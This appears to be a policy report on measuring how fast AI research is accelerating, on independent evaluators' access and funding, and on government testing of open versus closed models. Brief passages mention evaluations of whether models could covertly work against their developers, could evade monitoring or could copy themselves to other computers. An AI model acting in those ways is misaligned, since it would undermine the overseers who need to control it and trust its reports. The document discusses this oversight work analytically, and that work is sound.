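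To look for an acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a turning point and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the turning point at October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts about METR's graph, uses a recent slope of 29 points a year, which at METR's ratio would make the earlier slope about 15.

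The table gives METR's main figure and the alternatives. The last column shows how much Anthropic would have to cut its present growth to return to its earlier pace. For an acceleration of *r*, the cut is 1 − 1/*r*.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 47% (33 to 64%) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 9 to 66% |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 | 29% |
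| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | 50% (23 to 67%) |

An agreement requiring Anthropic to return to its old pace could therefore mean a cut the company would barely notice or a cut of two-thirds, depending on how the analyst handled the benchmarks.

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, because the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress on vaguer work may have been slower. But the estimate may also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

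### Whose past to compare it with

METR's baseline period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's scores rose in a nearly straight line during those 19 months, starting a little earlier or later would hardly matter. But METR warns that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates back to 2024, developed this into the main alternative explanation. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, by about the same factor, and the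 industry as a whole was not moving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's change should not be the same one, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later.

The explanation doesn't fit the dates well. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's scores began to climb faster, though it may not have trained such models on a large scale until later. Like nostalgebraist, METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace high since then.

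The figure of 1.4 for all developers has more than one possible explanation. If Anthropic's rivals have sped up less than it has since October 2025, including their models dilutes a real change at Anthropic. If they were already moving faster before that date, including them raises the old rate, and Anthropic's rise looks more like catching up. In that case, 1.9 would be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. The comparison is probably also uneven, because METR had Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not its rivals', which would make the rivals look slower in the most recent months. Still, 1.4 is more relevant than 1.9 to a limit on the whole industry.

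The baseline also affects a threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

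Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, since 1.9 is very close to 2 and the confidence interval extends well above 2. But the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate, while METR used the average over 19 months. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within that period, the ratio under the policy would be lower. The reference period would also affect a rule limiting growth to half its past rate, which would allow about 7.6 points a year on METR's baseline and 14.5 if the period were the year to October 2026.

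### Models that outsiders could not see

Anthropic had already published its own estimates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

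The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but the extra models matter more for the shape of the curve. With released models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. A single jump can look like a steeper slope if few models follow it.

Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year. In April a new and larger kind of model adds 7 points at once, and the old rate then continues. The total gain over the year to October is 22 points, the same as under a steady rise of 22 points a year. Anyone who compared only the first and last scores would therefore calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of almost 1.5 in both cases. The two cases differ in the last six months, when scores rise by 7.5 points after the jump but by 11 under the steady rise. An analyst needs several models from those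 months to tell the cases apart, so outsiders cannot do it if the developer has not released any.

dprkay tried this with the points in METR's published graph, using Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw it in several ways, including one with public models only. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well, though. On that reading the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9, and part of the past year's gain came from a move to bigger models that Anthropic may not be able to repeat every year.

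A baseline that relies on released models can miss progress inside a developer. If a developer kept its best model for internal use for six months, the curve for released models would flatten even as the developer's research sped up. METR is the only outside body known to have plotted Anthropic's unreleased models on the same curve as its released ones.

### How far compute and AI explain it

Training compute at AI companies was already growing quickly before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration at Anthropic only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. It states this conclusion more firmly than any other about the causes. Kaplan later disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is consistent with METR's conclusion, though outsiders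 cannot compare those models with the earlier ones.

The finding concerns training compute. At the companies whose spending is known, experiments and other research use far more compute than final training runs, and faster growth in compute for experiments could also speed up progress.

METR is much less sure how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. It currently estimates about 80%, and Infobae notes that METR considers the number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet do much research on its own. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because a faster employee does not make the whole company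 faster by the same factor.

Cotra uses a simple model to work out how large the effect on researchers would have to be. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Let *s* be the share of earlier growth that came from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before and total growth doubles, progress on algorithms has to become (1 + *s*) / *s* times as fast:

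- If *s* is one half, that is 3 times.
- If *s* is two-thirds, it is 2.5 times.

Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow faster, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as effective. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which makes new ones harder to find, so Cotra estimates that labour has to become about 10 times as effective.

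The estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that employees reported, but the agreement is not strong confirmation, because the 10 depends heavily on assumptions about the value of experiments and METR had good reasons to distrust the 12.

An outsider could have learned much less. In July a METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used Anthropic's public statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code to infer that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that colleagues disagreed. In Cotra's model, doubling labour makes progress on algorithms 1.4 times as fast and total progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's figure was a minimum, so it does not contradict METR's later result, but a regulator who relied on it would have had no evidence that the pace of total progress had come close to doubling.

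Cotra also points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Readers would need those reasons to choose between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's. METR has seen unpublished records of who made which advance and of how efficiency changed in pre-training and reinforcement learning. Those records could show whether reasoning training explains the faster pace.

### The August Risk Report in public and in private

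Two days after METR's team started work, Anthropic published its own account of the risks from its models. The public Risk Report was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe AI was making it twice as fast.

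Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and other unpublished data. Alongside its main assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

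Anthropic's "less than twice" in August and METR's "about twice" in November can both be true, because they compare different things. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared progress now with progress in the past. On METR's central figures, growth is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, growth would be about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's statement could therefore have been true in October as well as in August.

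METR's criticism therefore rests on more than the headline figures, since it saw both versions and judged that the public one gave too mild an impression overall. Outsiders cannot compare the two texts, and Anthropic has not published a figure from the private one. An agreement on pace would need to define the quantity before anyone measured it, because otherwise a developer could truthfully report whichever comparison gave the lower number.

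METR had disagreed with one of these reports before. In its review of the equivalent section of the February 2026 report, METR accepted that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report, too, relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. By August METR was measuring the kind of research speed-up that Anthropic had overlooked in February.

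METR could measure progress inside Anthropic because the company invited it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing the company, can order an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report when thezvi wrote about that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their terms, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could still publish its conclusion that it had seen no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, and its warning that it was not confident in this because its understanding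 had changed several times.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

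The argument about risk is serious because a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace would be valuable to every competitor, including those with weaker safety practices. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which reason applies to a given passage. METR found it difficult even to describe some of the redactions without revealing the sensitive information Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR tells readers that they must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

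McCandlish's reason applies better to the causes of the acceleration than to its rate. A rival learns little from an unnamed model's score in September, and Anthropic let METR publish its graph with the unreleased models included. dprkay used that graph to fit other lines to the data and got a different slope. Readers cannot check the scores, because most of the benchmarks behind the AECI are internal. Still, setting a limit on pace requires knowing the rate first, and the redactions have damaged that part of the assessment least.

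How far to trust the rest of METR's findings depends partly on METR itself. It takes no payment for such work, and it published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. Its team initially thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. But the team disagreed internally, and Anthropic controlled what it could see. Another group with the same documents might have put AI's share at 50% or 90%, but no other group can currently use them to make its own estimate.

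thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but suggests that Congress read the full report and pursue the journalist Kelsey Piper's idea of a subpoena. People outside the company could then examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided that nobody leaked it. Congress has few staff who could interpret records of algorithmic efficiency, so it would probably need technical help from a body willing to question METR's interpretation.

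McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. A month later, on 4 December, Kaplan published the company's loss curve, one kind of data that METR had seen in private. A loss curve shows how quickly pre-training has improved, but not how much of the improvement came from AI or whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

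## Embedded evaluators and paid auditors

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced terms for admitting embedded evaluators, including METR. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Embedded evaluators can also look at how a company trains and monitors its models. Their agreements mostly concern safety rather than pace, but anyone measuring a baseline from inside a company would have to settle the same questions of access, money and publication.

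### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a three-tier scheme for outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-level access.

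Only METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic holds back the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

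Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those for METR's study of Anthropic's pace, which let the company remove anything that was not already public. But they may not help much with a baseline. Infobae notes that Anthropic gives information about compute and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. If that is one of the predefined categories, METR could see every figure a baseline needs but publish very few of them.

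SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models operate, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Faculty, a paid evaluator, may therefore start with weaker publication rights than METR, which Anthropic does not pay.

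METR's rights came out of hard bargaining. Amodei had written in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Both companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the embedded teams work.

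### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and passages from the announcements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

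| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also test its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
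| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

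Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer told an assessor under this rule that a training run had used twice the compute given in an internal summary. An assessor with the run's logs could check the claim and publish it. Without the logs, the assessor would need OpenAI's attestation, and if OpenAI refused, readers would learn only that it had declined to attest to something. The rule keeps hearsay out of reports, which is useful because employees can be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of facts that only its staff know.

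Several researchers think this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

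Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but he thinks the terms fail to meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI cited its obligations under a White House accord without mentioning the September pledge. The critics are right about access, because under the published terms assessors need permission to talk to staff and ordinary employees don't.

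None of the four has the job of measuring compute or the pace of progress. METR comes closest, because it will have attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which outside estimators lack. It could perhaps work out a compute figure from them if OpenAI allowed it, but METR's agreed task is to look for misbehaviour.

An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows how an evaluator can soften a report even though the company has no veto. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, for two days. The visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but acknowledged, Reuters reports, that they had worried about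 deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

### Three dismissals

In early October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

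Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, its IT staff had not removed it when she asked, and she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. All three warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders.

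OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter about preserving people's ability to monitor advanced models, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

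OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues, with a short list of exceptions, gives its employees a clearer rule.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for evaluating models and is funded by donations. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million raised over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It accepts free access to models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*. This access can be worth a lot, given the cost of test runs like those on ARC-AGI-3. METR could probably pay for such runs from its donations, but donations cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

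Even when an evaluator works unpaid, the company being evaluated can have a say in how the results are described. When METR tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, mentions this arrangement alongside Anthropic's much closer ties to Accenture.

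Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than its fee if it writes an unwelcome report. In an open letter in September, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

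Accenture still has some advantages. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and could not examine every developer in depth, while Accenture is a large firm that does not need Anthropic's business to survive. Anthropic justifies the payment by the urgency of the work. It says money for evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Other nonprofits are discussing pilots with Anthropic that they would fund themselves.

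A company can also influence evaluators who hope to earn money from it later. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about assessors who own shares in a developer or later take a job there. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The closest parallel in AI is Accenture's joint business with Anthropic. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that at least its founders were not looking for a quick sale.

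### What is voluntary and what is law

Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The one-page document does not specify how the outside reviews should work, and it has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding". A company could presumably keep the monitoring pledge by running tests of its own choosing, without showing anyone the scores.

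States are starting to regulate AI auditors. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed such organisations in 2025, under a plan for the government to license private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Licensing and registration determine who may act as an auditor, but they do not by themselves require developers to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 is meant to require the largest developers to do so.

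The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would also rely on independent verification organisations. Fathom, which helped draft it, argues that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will be tempted to approve whatever they see, and that government oversight would prevent this. OpenAI told one of the sponsors that it supports this part of the bill, according to CNBC.

The accord's pledge to monitor capabilities is the closest thing to a baseline, but it does not commit the companies to a common test or to publishing a rate of growth. The audits do not provide a baseline either. An auditor who checks a company against safety criteria may need to look at capability tests, and a law's compute threshold may determine which companies face an audit, but auditors do not have to certify how much compute a model used or how fast scores are rising. The EU's AI Office can already demand such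 records. A state could fairly easily require auditors to certify these figures, but it would then have to decide who chooses the auditor and who pays, which a licence does not settle.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on that question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required plants in polluting industries to have a yearly environmental audit. The state certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

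The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated about a fifth of the readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
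- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%, and a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences between honest and dishonest firms do not explain the improvement. The plants then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

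The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without the back-checks. It also raised many auditors' fees, so some of the improvement may have come from paying them enough to take the measurements.

A similar scheme for AI would have to work with far fewer companies and auditors. Random assignment requires several qualified auditors whom every developer would accept, and at present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. A ban on working inside two companies at once, one of the safeguards under discussion in October, would shrink the choice further. A central pool would also be more fragile. If four developers each supplied a quarter of the money, any one of them could do serious damage by leaving, so the payments would have to be compulsory.

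Back-checks would have to be more frequent too. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance that at least one will be (1 − 0.8^10). An auditor who certifies one growth figure a year for one developer would face only a 20% chance. With so few developers, though, a second team could check every figure.

The second team would need the same access as the first, which is harder to arrange at an AI company than at a chimney. A second check would work best for recorded facts, such as the chips and hours used in a training run or the scores from a fixed test. It would work less well for judgements, such as AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration, because a disagreement between the teams would not show that either had been dishonest.

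Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant, so an honest reading had consequences, whereas the White House accord provides no penalty for a bad report.

The experiment is therefore most relevant to Accenture, whose client chose it and pays it. It is a good reason to route such fees through a pool and have someone else repeat the measurements. It is much less relevant to METR, which already refuses payment and depends on developers mainly for access. The law required the Gujarat plants to admit an auditor, so the experiment could not test whether evaluators stay honest when a company can stop inviting them.

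## Government institutes and their international network

A government can also do the measuring itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded and employ technical staff who write tests, run them on new models and publish results. But neither can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and in September 2026 AISI found that its access also depended on the White House.

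### Access without a legal right

AISI, founded in 2023, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, puts its budget at about £66 million a year. AISI publishes results on cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and autonomy. The autonomy category includes simplified AI research and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Developers voluntarily submit models to AISI before release, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand documents and impose fines.

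CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST describes it as the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. As a result, much of what it publishes concerns Chinese models.

Government testers can hold security clearances, which lets them ask intelligence agencies what a real attack would require. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI center CAISI in June 2025, it asked the center to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks and to coordinate with the defence and intelligence agencies. CAISI's reports on Chinese models rely on ordinary benchmarks, some of them private. Classified information probably matters more for judging whether a model could help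 build a weapon than for measuring how fast models improve.

The state also decides what its institute may publish, so it can delay results just as a developer with a redaction right could. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do with them.

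In September 2026, AISI had trouble getting access to new US models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to selected US organisations only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

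A US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been less settled than the official suggested.

The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a Bloomberg interview carried by NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan was asked whether the arrangement would last. He was confident about the latest models but said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

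Blocking access to a model for even a few weeks can damage a baseline. If the missing model sets a record, AISI's curve of frontier progress will be too flat. AISI can pay for access to a model on public sale, but it could not do that with Mythos 5.1. It had its own money and chose its own methods, and the developer had previously been willing to cooperate, but it still could not get access when a foreign government objected.

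### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw it. Governments therefore want to know how soon a capability that appears in a closed model will appear in an open one, so that people defending against cyberattacks, for instance, can estimate how long they have to prepare. Several bodies have measured this lag, so comparing their results is a good way to test how far independent measurers agree.

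yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a clear definition. Let *D* be the release date of an open model and *T* the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well:

lag = *D* − *T*

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its Capabilities Index (ECI) for January to May 2026. CAISI estimated in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a newer Chinese model with American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined both Chinese models and put the lag at four to seven months.

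| Tester | Open model | Tests | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | ECI | Varies | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
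| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |

The choice of tasks explains a good part of the spread. Changing the tasks moved AISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's lag by almost three months and CAISI's by two months. AISI's short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, and the model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Its long tests include "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the comparison on long tests as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

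The choice of closed model for comparison can matter just as much. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, while CAISI matched it with GPT-5, from August. Epoch AI's index scores those two closed models almost equally, at 149.9 and 150.0, but the lag for an open model at that level is three months longer if the tester uses GPT-5. The definition above would require the earlier date. AISI may still have been right to choose Opus 4.5, since two models that are equal overall can differ in cyber skills.

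The choice of statistical rule can also change the measured lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi had not caught up on the best estimates, but its interval is wide enough that it could well pass the 5% rule.

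CAISI's scoring method resembles Epoch AI's, but it works with individual questions. It gives each model a capability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

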